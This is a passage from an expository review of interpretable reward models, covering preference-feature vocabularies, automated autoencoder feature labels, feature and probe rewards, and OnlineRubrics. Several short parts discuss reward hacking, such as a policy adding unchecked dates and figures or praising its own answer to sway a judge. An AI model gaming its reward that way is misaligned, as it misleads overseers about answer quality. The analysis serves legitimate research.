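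On the same dataset, another feature, for practical answers that do not turn the question into an ethical or social critique, gains 36 points. Both features may reflect the same objection, but separate regressions cannot show whether they do. "Dislikes sustainability" and "dislikes being lectured" explain many of the same choices, but they would be very different terms in an objective.

An average also hides disagreement among annotators. The least popular property on Community Alignment is prose instead of lists, at −48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. The estimate assumes that individual weights follow a bell curve. The same calculation puts about 10% of annotators in favour of sustainability. The researchers suggest giving each user a personal weight for low-risk features such as layout, but not for political ones. This improved predictions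 only slightly, but it shows how a readable list of features lets a developer decide which preferences to act on.

### Starting with reasons

Wojtowicz and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would guess a preference for names early in the alphabet. A standard preference model has no such common sense and treats every difference as an equally plausible reason. Language models can usually name sensible reasons when asked, so the researchers use one to build the vocabulary, in five stages:

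1. The program draws 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model imagines a large, diverse group of people choosing between them, and writes five reasons for each side. This produces about 1,000 reasons.
3. The model merges the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses those into 10 or 15 named dimensions. Each runs from a low pole to a high one, such as "Not Humorous" to "Very Humorous" for films.
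4. The model compares pairs of options on each dimension, twice with the order swapped, and the program discards inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the rest into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the direction in an embedding space that best reproduces those scores, so the program can place a new option on each dimension without consulting the model again.

None of these stages uses human choices. Movva and colleagues also use only the answers to train their autoencoder and label its 32 features. In both systems, people's choices only set the weights of existing terms, whereas the earlier prompting method shows the model each choice before asking for a principle. If the language model does not generate a reason in the second stage, people's choices cannot add it later.

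To learn one person's weights θ, the program finds the values that minimise

− Σ log P(actual choice) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for giving a low probability to what the person chose. The middle part pulls all weights towards zero, which stops a handful of choices from producing extreme weights. The last part pulls them towards θ̄, the weights that the person's feedback implies, and μ sets how much to trust that feedback. With μ = 2, a weight of 1 where the feedback implies 3 adds a penalty of 4, while with μ = 0 the feedback has no effect.

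People give feedback after each choice, when the screen shows three dimensions on which the options differ strongly, each with an inference such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version of the experiment, people could affirm or remove each inference. Affirming it kept the value the program had already assigned, and removing it counted as zero, so people couldn't report that the opposite was true. In another version, they could move each inference to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program averages these responses and rescales them to get θ̄.

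### Two studies with people

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two online studies. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in everyday moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers tested how well the program predicted each choice from the other 19.

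For the roughly one-third of participants who gave no feedback, the researchers compared ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the same embedding space. The named dimensions predicted choices better, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though. The researchers also tried principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the options vary most, regardless of what those directions mean. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films. People can therefore have readable terms without losing accuracy, at least compared with other short lists. But the film result is poor evidence that the names capture people's real reasons, because ten unnamed directions predicted the choices about as well.

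The remaining participants gave feedback, and the researchers compared predictions made with and without it. Both sets of predictions used the named dimensions. Participants also saw two profiles of their own preferences, one made with feedback and one without, and rated on a six-point scale which was more accurate. A positive rating favours the profile made with feedback.

| Study and type of feedback | Accuracy gain, tuned settings (points) | Accuracy gain, settings used live (points) | Rating of profile |
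|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

The tuned settings come from a later analysis, which chose the feedback strength using some participants and tested it on others. The live settings produced the profiles that people saw. At the live settings, only the 1.8-point gain is statistically distinguishable from zero.

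After a few choices, predictions that used feedback were much more accurate than those that did not, but the difference disappeared as choices accumulated. This makes sense, because a program that has seen only three choices can learn much more from a remark about disliking violence than one that has seen twenty.

### Approval as a test

People who affirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting profile, but their feedback did not help predict their choices. The effect size that Wojtowicz and colleagues report implies a 95% interval of roughly −2.1 to +0.7 points, so the feedback is unlikely to have produced a gain as large as the 4.5 points on dilemmas.

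The gap between approval and accuracy is wider at the live settings. Neither type of feedback measurably improved accuracy on films there, yet the film profiles got the two highest ratings. Four results are too few to establish that approval and accuracy diverge in general, and the two studies differ in other ways. For instance, Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to put their taste in films into words.

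The procedure itself may explain much of the approval. Each inference largely restates the choice that produced it. For example, when someone picks the film with more action, the program shows them a statement that they like action. Agreeing gives the program little new information. Later they see a profile built partly from statements they have already agreed with, so we should expect them to recognise themselves in it.

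The profiles may still capture something the accuracy test misses. The study asked what people would rather watch "right now", and someone who sincerely loves historical authenticity may still want a comedy tonight. The profile would then describe a lasting taste while the choice reflects a passing mood, and a developer might reasonably care more about the taste. Participants also rated the feedback version's predictions for new pairs of films as more accurate, by 0.70 points in the affirm-or-remove group. However, each person rated only one prediction from each version, with the predicted film already highlighted, so this rating could be another form of approval. The study doesn't establish whether the profiles capture lasting tastes or only win approval.

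Asking for people's approval can still screen out profiles they find alien or offensive, but it can't distinguish a true description from an agreeable one. People are also often poor judges of their own reasons, as Movva and colleagues note when they discuss annotators' explanations. Anyone reviewing a new term would therefore have to check its predictions separately, on choices that weren't used to create it.

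### What each vocabulary leaves out

A missing term is hard to notice because the remaining terms still make sense. The features of Movva and colleagues are limited first by the answers that people saw. If both answers in every pair expressed secular values, no number of votes could reveal a preference for religious values.

Whoever generates the answers limits the vocabulary before any annotator votes, as two of the datasets show. Annotators received the same instructions for Community Alignment and PRISM, both collections of conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 different models, and many of its features concern whether and how a model engages with a difficult subject. Community Alignment used one model instructed to vary the values in its answers, and its features concern content such as luxury, community and the environment.

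Movva and colleagues deliberately left correctness out of their features. They removed questions with objectively right answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is true. A reward built from these features alone would have no term that distinguishes a correct dosage from a wrong one.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also generated a vocabulary for chatbot answers but did not test it with people. Its 15 dimensions include conciseness, structure, clarity, emotional resonance and sustainability, but none covers accuracy or refusal. This may be partly because the researchers instructed the model to avoid judgements of quality and gave "It has better acting" as an example of a bad reason. That rule would probably also have excluded "It is true" as a reason.

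These 15 dimensions cover only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films and 17% for wines. Coverage is the share of the differences between embeddings that lies along the named dimensions, not the share of choices they explain. The best possible 15 directions would have covered about 43%, so a short list could have captured far more. Some of the missing variation may not matter, though. The researchers measured coverage on random pairs from only 50 answers, and if they responded to different questions, much of the variation would be in subject matter, which is rarely a reason to prefer one answer to another.

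A language model asked for reasons may also tend to produce respectable ones. Movva and colleagues compared their method with the prompting method of Findeis and colleagues, using each method's top ten terms on each of five datasets. Of the 50 terms from each method, 43 of theirs and 28 from prompting predicted choices. When they put both sets into the same regressions, 34 and 21 still did, so each method found things the other missed. Prompting produced broad principles about creativity, clarity and direct answers, and on Arena it missed the preference for unsafe content. Few people would say they chose a response because the other model refused to write the scene, and a model imagining their reasons may not say so either. The evidence for this is thin, since the 50 answers Wojtowicz and colleagues used may not have included any refusals.

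People also have less control over these vocabularies than the word "edit" suggests. In both systems, language models name the terms. Participants in the film study could change how much each of the ten dimensions counted for them, but they could not add or reword any. None of the dimensions concerned the cast, although the embeddings included each film's leading actors. Someone who picks films for a favourite actor could have removed every inference on the screen, and the program would have recorded a row of zeros, but they could not have added their actual reason.

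## Machine-written labels for internal features, and rewards built on them

A language model's internal features offer a far larger vocabulary than ten or fifteen named dimensions. Sparse autoencoders can extract millions of these features, too many for people to label, so researchers have a second language model do it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this method in 2023 for single neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) scaled it up for autoencoder features. If the labels are right, a developer could build a reward from such features and still read every term.

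### Writing and scoring a label

Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through a model (a token is a word or part of one) and recorded each feature's activation, its value at each token. To get a description of each feature, they gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 excerpts in which the feature was active. Each excerpt was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Llama described one feature, active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", as words of movement or change that often indicate a return. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an agent that proposes several descriptions, tests and refines them, and ranks the results.

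One way to measure a label's accuracy, used by OpenAI, is to have a judge model read the label and predict the feature's value on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The research group EleutherAI points out that a label can score well even if it is too broad. If a feature responds to the word "stop" only in some contexts, a judge that marks the word in every text could still achieve a high correlation.

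A simpler test, called detection, shows the judge whole texts and asks which ones activate the feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the score as

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[prediction = truth]

where M is the number of test texts, and the term after the sum is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 texts per feature. Ten are random, two are the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and the last two come from a draw that favours stronger activations.

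Suppose a feature labelled "apologies" is strongly active on apologies and more weakly active on any polite phrase. The judge correctly predicts "active" for the two strongest texts and "inactive" for the ten random ones, but it misses the other two active texts, which contain "please" and "thank you" but no apology. The label scores 12/14, or 0.86. A judge that ignored the label and always predicted "inactive" would score 10/14, or 0.71, so most of the 0.86 comes from easy rejections.

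Paulo and colleagues used a harder set. They ranked each feature's activations by strength, took ten texts from each tenth of the ranking, and added 100 inactive texts. If only the texts from the top two tenths are apologies, the same label gets 20 + 100 = 120 of 200 right, an accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Real labels fail in this way too. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but their accuracy fell quickly on weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range stayed more accurate, though some were too broad to mean much. A narrow label is a particular problem in a reward, because the reward counts every activation, including the weaker nine-tenths.

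Sometimes a feature has no precise label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people saw several texts that activated the same feature and one that did not, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time when the texts were the feature's strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. The pattern people can see in a feature's strongest examples is often unclear in the rest.

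Checking labels costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs about $200, and that scoring the labels by detection on 100 texts each costs about $5,900. The automatic scores are a reasonable substitute for human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for a related test called fuzzing.

### Passing the test without the label

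In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked whether a program could pass such a test without seeing the label. Chen used 1,001 stored test runs from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. The runs covered 500 features of GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model.

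The software that built these tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive texts and 1.9 in active ones. Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks and takes the number of marks in inactive texts as an input. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive texts) was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. A version that did not need the number in advance scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

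The judges probably did not rely on the marks. When Chen gave active and inactive texts the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while Llama 3.1 70B scored almost the same as before. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of autoencoders are wrong. But a score of 0.838 alone does not show how much the label contributed to it.

A more informative check is to give the judge another feature's label. For 49 features, Chen had a commercial model predict activations on new text, which was cut at random points so that the model couldn't use position as a clue. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.331 when the model read the right labels and at 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. The labels clearly carry information, although predictions based on them account for only about a tenth of the variation in activations.

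### The same meaning in another form

OpenAI warned from the start that a high-scoring label could do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Software can convert text between the two letter by letter without changing the words.

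Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and had native speakers check reworded versions of them. The study used Gemma 3 27B, autoencoders with 16,384 features, and labels from Neuronpedia. The test included only features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders", rather than grammar or language. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

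| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and they missed Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as Latin script. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Labels from a second language model gave the same pattern, which suggests that the gap comes from the features and not from one labeller's wording. Karne proposes that the gap arises because models are trained on much less Serbian, especially in Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but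 the study does not test it.

The design exaggerates the Serbian gap somewhat. Every feature in the test had already responded to the English and Russian versions, so the test favored rewordings of those versions. Karne acknowledges this and notes that it does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. The study also measured features only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. A more general feature may also have replaced the missing one, in which case the model did not lose the meaning.

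Even so, a reward that uses such a feature will probably work unevenly. With these miss rates, a penalty for dangerous advice would miss about one such answer in fourteen when the advice was reworded in English and one in three when it was in Cyrillic Serbian, though the feature's label would be the same in both cases.

### Text that a feature ought to catch

Features also fail to activate on plain English text that looks just like their own examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short examples that activated a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

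Most features did well. The main test used a dictionary of about a million features from the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of the features tested, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. So a high label score makes poor sensitivity unlikely but does not rule it out.

To check whether the new texts were simply bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the original examples without knowing which was which. The annotators judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. The failures were therefore due to the features rather than to bad imitations.

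One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one. A "maths" feature may stay inactive on an algebra problem because an "algebra" feature is active instead. This would help explain why larger dictionaries did worse. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of a million. A finer vocabulary gives a developer more precise terms, but each one covers its concept less completely.

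These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers left out rare features and any that needed a long context, which removed about 79% of the largest dictionary. They also wrote the new texts from a feature's examples rather than its label. In early trials, adding the label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. A reviewer who expects a feature to respond to everything its label describes would therefore find more gaps than this test did.

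### Whether a feature comes back

Developers retrain autoencoders when they change the model or the data, but want to keep their labels and weights. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many features survive when the amount of training data changes. They trained reference autoencoders on 500 million tokens and others on 5, 25 or 50 million, keeping the other settings the same.

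They then paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the reference autoencoder. A match was strict if the encoder and the decoder gave the same counterpart, both with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). On Gemma 2 2B, strict matches for one type of autoencoder rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For another type, they rose from 28% to 47%.

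The smaller autoencoders rebuilt the model's internal state almost as well as the reference did, and their labels sometimes scored higher. Good label scores therefore don't show whether retraining would produce the same features. In one moderately similar pair, one feature was labeled "words related to medical topics, particularly cancer", while the label of its counterpart in the reference autoencoder described mathematical expressions and code. In a very similar pair, both labels described comparative adjectives. A team that retrains its autoencoder can't safely transfer a feature's weight to the nearest new feature without checking how similar the two are.

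This experiment changed the amount of data, which disrupts features more than retraining on the same data does. But a new random starting point alone can change many features, as it did in the two autoencoders that Movva and colleagues trained on preference data. Ghosh and colleagues report that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found the features that change contribute little to rebuilding the model's state or to its predictions. If that holds generally, a developer could train several autoencoders and use only the features that recur in all of them.

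### A reward made of labelled features

Even if a feature's label is right at first, using the feature in a reward may lead to reward hacking that breaks the link between the feature and the property its label names. Suppose a feature is active on exact dates and figures, which in ordinary answers usually mean that the writer checked the facts. A model rewarded for this feature can learn to add dates and figures without checking anything. The studies of languages, sensitivity and retraining bear only on whether labels are right, because none of the models they examined was being trained on a reward that used the features.

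The Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM) of Zhang and colleagues puts labelled features directly into the scoring formula:

reward = Σ zᵢ × wᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the end of the answer, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers first trained an autoencoder on 50 million sequences of web text, using the internal state halfway through a Llama 3 model at the last token of each sentence. They then discarded the model's upper layers, attached the weights to the features, and trained on about 80,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. This second stage changed the weights and the layers below the encoder, but not the encoder itself.

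Nobody had named the features at this point. GPT-4o wrote the labels afterwards, from texts that activated each feature, and rarely active features got none. The system therefore uses weighted terms before anyone knows what they stand for. One advantage of writing the labels last is that they describe the features as they are after the lower layers have changed.

One feature, labelled "Harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.000877, so an answer that activates it at a strength of 100 loses about 0.09 points. If an operator doubles the weight, that answer loses about 0.18 points, while answers that do not activate the feature keep the same score. Changing the weight is much simpler than retraining an ordinary reward model, provided that the label is accurate.

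Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the labels are accurate. GPT-4o rated how consistent each feature's examples were, on a scale of 1 to 5, but it gave the rating in the same reply as the description and based both on the same examples. Some published examples fit their labels badly. Those for "Ethical considerations" include a routine invitation to ask further questions, and those for "Derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about a bartender and advice to live frugally. An operator who raised the weight on "Ethical considerations" might get a chatbot that ends every answer by offering more help.

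SARM works well as a scorer. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer. The best of the other models listed, which was several times larger, scored 72.5. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, and training the autoencoder on every token instead of sentence endings gave 71.5. The learned features evidently help, though none of the comparisons used an otherwise identical reward model without such a layer. SARM was weaker than GPT-4.1 on factual accuracy, scoring 68.5 against 82.9.

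To test whether the reward could be controlled, Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly moved for everything else, including bad answers to the same prompts. This shows that a well-chosen weight has a narrow effect. But the researchers had chosen the feature by how its activity differed between preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset, not by its label, so the test doesn't show that an operator could find the right weight by reading labels. They also didn't train a chatbot against the reward, so they did not test whether its features would keep tracking the same properties during such training.

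A good label would not by itself let an operator control the chatbot, either. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders and compared their label scores with how well amplifying their features steers a model's writing. When they compared autoencoders in pairs, the one with better labels was also better at steering only about 65% of the time. The connection vanished among features selected for a large effect on the model's predictions. This weak connection matters less for a reward like SARM's, which only reads the features.

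### Training a model against its features

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to make fewer false claims, using internal features as rewards. They chose falsehood as the property to detect in advance, so no language model proposed or labelled it. The features come from probes, small networks that read a model's internal state and estimate, for example, the probability that a claim in the text is false. Each probe learned to reproduce the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web. Those verdicts give the probe's output its meaning, much as a label is supposed to do for an autoencoder feature.

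The chatbot was Gemma 3 12B, and the prompts came from a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. If a claim looks false, the chatbot must decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it. One of two further probes then scores the retraction or correction:

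reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores legibility and relevance from the text. The reward multiplies the three parts, so a garbled correction gets a low reward even if its probe score is high. Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, so the researchers also pushed the mix towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original chatbot. It includes probes that check each answer as the chatbot writes it, and a procedure that picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of the 58 points come from the trained chatbot making fewer false claims in the first place. Fixing or retracting claims adds 13, and leaving those corrections in the answer adds 35, seemingly because it makes the chatbot more careful in what it writes next. With the same checks and its own corrections left in the answer,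 the original chatbot made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so about half of the benefit did not require training against any feature.

The trained chatbot made fewer errors while making about as many claims. Without corrections inserted, its answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained chatbot's answer 50.9% of the time. Results on standard tests were nearly unchanged, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad exam. The probes also cost far less than the grader they imitate. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini would have cost $344,000.

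Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes kept tracking their property. Training might have altered the chatbot's internal state in ways that made the probes inaccurate, so they ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the trained chatbot's text. After training, they also tried the probes on the trained chatbot's own internal state. In this test of a single training run, the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same.

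A frozen copy can't prevent the text itself from changing in ways that let corrections score well without being true. The evidence here is also encouraging, because the share of corrections and retractions that Gemini judged successful rose during training. This evidence covers 360 training steps, and the researchers say further training might give a different result.

However, the probes caught only 56% of the false claims in the trained chatbot's answers, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the false claims caught, the chatbot corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. The probe for false claims had looked very accurate on held-out examples, with an AUC of 0.94, but Gemini had already picked out the claims for it. The test on the chatbot's answers used a different measure and relied on another probe to find the claims, so it is unclear how much training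 affected the 44% miss rate.

A probe can also be wrong about what counts as false, because it is trained on Gemini's labels, including the mistaken ones. Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools it had used to label the training data. If it regularly labeled some popular myth as true, the probes would learn to do the same, and the evaluation would count the chatbot's repetition of the myth as correct. The researchers audited the verdicts by hand to look for such errors.

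## Rubrics that gain criteria during training

A rubric's terms start out as sentences, so nobody has to work out afterwards what they stand for. They are also easy to add, and in several systems a language model writes new criteria while training is under way. The reward usually has this form:

reward = Σ wₖ × gₖ / Σ (positive wₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. In the chest-pain rubric, with weights of 5 (ambulance), 3 (duration of the pain) and −2 (unprompted dose), the positive weights add up to 8. An answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance earns 5/8, or 0.63. If it also recommends a dose, it earns (5 − 2)/8, or 0.38. (The earlier formula gave 0.7 and 0.5 because it awarded points for avoiding a fault instead of deducting them for committing it.)

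The systems in this section train with GRPO, a method in which the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A criterion, new or old, therefore has an effect only if some answers in the group meet it and others fail it. Its influence then depends on its weight relative to the other criteria. The denominator of the reward formula cancels out because it is the same for the whole group.

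### From a difference to a criterion

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) present OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria at every training step. They argue that criteria written in advance mostly describe what a good answer contains, and cannot anticipate every fault that appears as the policy learns. For example, a policy may learn to praise its own answer by writing "The following advice is the most relevant", which can convince a judge that the advice is relevant.

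Rezaei and colleagues' main example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, with weight 9, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers meet it. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that the white solid is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. They consider the first addition useful and the second unnecessary, but the rubric gives both answers full marks.

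For each prompt, OnlineRubrics works as follows:

1. The current policy and a control model each write eight answers. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the answers in pairs, one from each model, along with the existing rubric. It turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new criteria, and gives each a positive whole-number weight.
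3. A language model merges overlapping criteria and combines their weights, which typically leaves about eight.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and training updates the policy.

Each step starts with an empty list of added criteria. Because o3-mini can only assign positive weights, it has to phrase a fault as something to avoid. It is also instructed to look for reward hacking and to base every criterion on one of the two answers.

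Suppose o3-mini adds "states that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide" with weight 3 and "avoids details unrelated to the question" with weight 2. The first limewater answer still scores 14/14, while the second falls to 9/14, or 0.64. Training now favours the first answer, as Rezaei and colleagues intended. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the statement that earns the extra 3 points is false. The method does not check whether a statement is true before rewarding it.

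### What Proposition 1 assumes

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward U is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and that the rubric's reward R includes only some of them, with the right weights. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's internal numbers to raise the reward. Their Proposition 1 limits how far the rubric's gradient g_R can be from the true gradient g_U:

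‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ G × Σ |wᵢ| (summed over the missing criteria)

G measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to changes in those internal numbers. The proof starts from the fact that the two gradients differ only because of U − R, the missing criteria's contribution to the score. Each grade is 0 or 1, so this contribution can't exceed the total size of the missing weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then turns this limit on the reward error into a limit on the gradient error. If the missing criteria have weights 3 and 2, the gradient error is at most 5G, and adding the criterion with weight 3 reduces that limit to 2G.

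This argument works only if the added criterion really belongs to the true set and has the right weight. To see what happens otherwise, let vₖ be a criterion's weight in the rubric and wₖ its true weight, which is 0 if the criterion doesn't matter. Then

U − R = Σ (wₖ − vₖ) × gₖ

and the same proof gives

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ G × Σ |wₖ − vₖ|

A criterion missing from the rubric has v = 0 and contributes |w| to the limit, as in the original proposition. A false criterion has w = 0, so adding it raises the limit by its full weight, |v|. Adding a true criterion with w above 0 lowers the limit only if the rubric gives it a weight between 0 and 2w. For example, if its true weight is 2 and o3-mini gives it 5, adding it raises the limit.

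Adding a criterion with the wrong sign is worse than leaving it out. Suppose the correct weights are −3 for the false statement about limewater and +2 for avoiding unrelated details. If the rubric has neither criterion, the limit is 5G. If o3-mini adds them at +3 and +2, the second error disappears but the first doubles, and the limit rises to 6G.

A higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger error. A criterion with no value of its own can still help if it tends to go with one that is missing, as when well-organised answers are also more accurate. An earlier line of the proof gives a more precise measure, in which the error depends on how much U − R varies between answers. By that measure, a false criterion met by a share p of answers adds at most G × |v| × √(p(1 − p)). This amount is largest when half the answers meet the criterion, at half of G × |v|, and falls to about a tenth of G × |v|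 when one in a hundred does.

The proposition also assumes that the judge's grades are correct. Rezaei and colleagues had people grade answers to 1,000 prompts and compared their grades with those of several judge models. The judges' average AUC was 0.811 on general questions and 0.768 on expert ones, so some error remains even when a criterion is true and has the right weight. They present the method as a step towards a tighter limit, not as a way to recover the full set of true criteria.

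### How much of the rubric is new

In one of their published examples, a chemist wants to make 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane from the glyoxal in their lab. People wrote 20 criteria, 14 of which had positive weights, totalling 51. With the original model as the control, OnlineRubrics added 13 more with a total weight of 43, so a language model supplied 46% of the rubric's positive weight. One added criterion requires a concise answer with only the necessary steps and hazards, but others require monitoring procedures, purification, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. Another allows a different starting material if cost or safety strongly justifies it, although the chemist asked to use glyoxal and the human-written criteria include no such exception.

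Five of the six criteria listed for the other version of the method, which uses the previous policy as the control, have nothing to do with the chemistry question. They concern a protein called NRF1 or its effects on human neurons. This may be a mistake in preparing the figure. If those criteria were used to score the chemistry answers, they probably did little harm, because every answer would have failed them.

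*RARE* (2026) describes a system that keeps a rubric useful by replacing criteria, rather than adding more, once they no longer distinguish between answers. The number of criteria and the maximum points for each stay the same, so a growing list doesn't dilute the original criteria. However, each replacement removes something that used to count.

### Results against human-written rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts with human-written rubrics. The table shows results on three outside tests. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the trained model's answers with another model's, and the table gives the percentage of wins. Judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled version. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the table gives the percentage correct after training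 on expert prompts.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Synthetic | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus a fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
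| Human-written, plus OnlineRubrics (previous policy as control) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics beat human-written rubrics alone on all four of these measures and on the five others that Rezaei and colleagues report. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 points after correcting for length. Using one list of general requirements for every prompt gets almost the same length-corrected result. The GPQA gain of 1.9 points is about four of the test's 198 questions.

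The method's results on held-out prompts are more convincing, because only human-written criteria counted toward those scores. The average score rose from 61.0 to 63.2 on general prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones. The added criteria therefore did not, on average, make responses worse at meeting the human-written ones.

Comparing two answers also seems to matter. When o3-mini wrote criteria from one answer at a time, the policy's scores on the held-out rubrics rose almost as much, to 62.9 and 40.9. But its score on GPQA, which tests science questions, fell to 33.6, below the original model's.

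OnlineRubrics did less well in an outside test. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran it on HealthBench, the medical test with physician-written criteria. On the hard questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.04 before training, 15.82 after training on the physicians' criteria and 5.92 after training with OnlineRubrics. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.47 with the physicians' criteria and 20.23 with OnlineRubrics. Ding and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and ran each experiment once. They also describe OnlineRubrics as accumulating criteria, whereas the original discards them after each step. So this is weak evidence that OnlineRubrics does harm, but its gains clearly don't carry over to every setting.

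### Criteria written by people and by models

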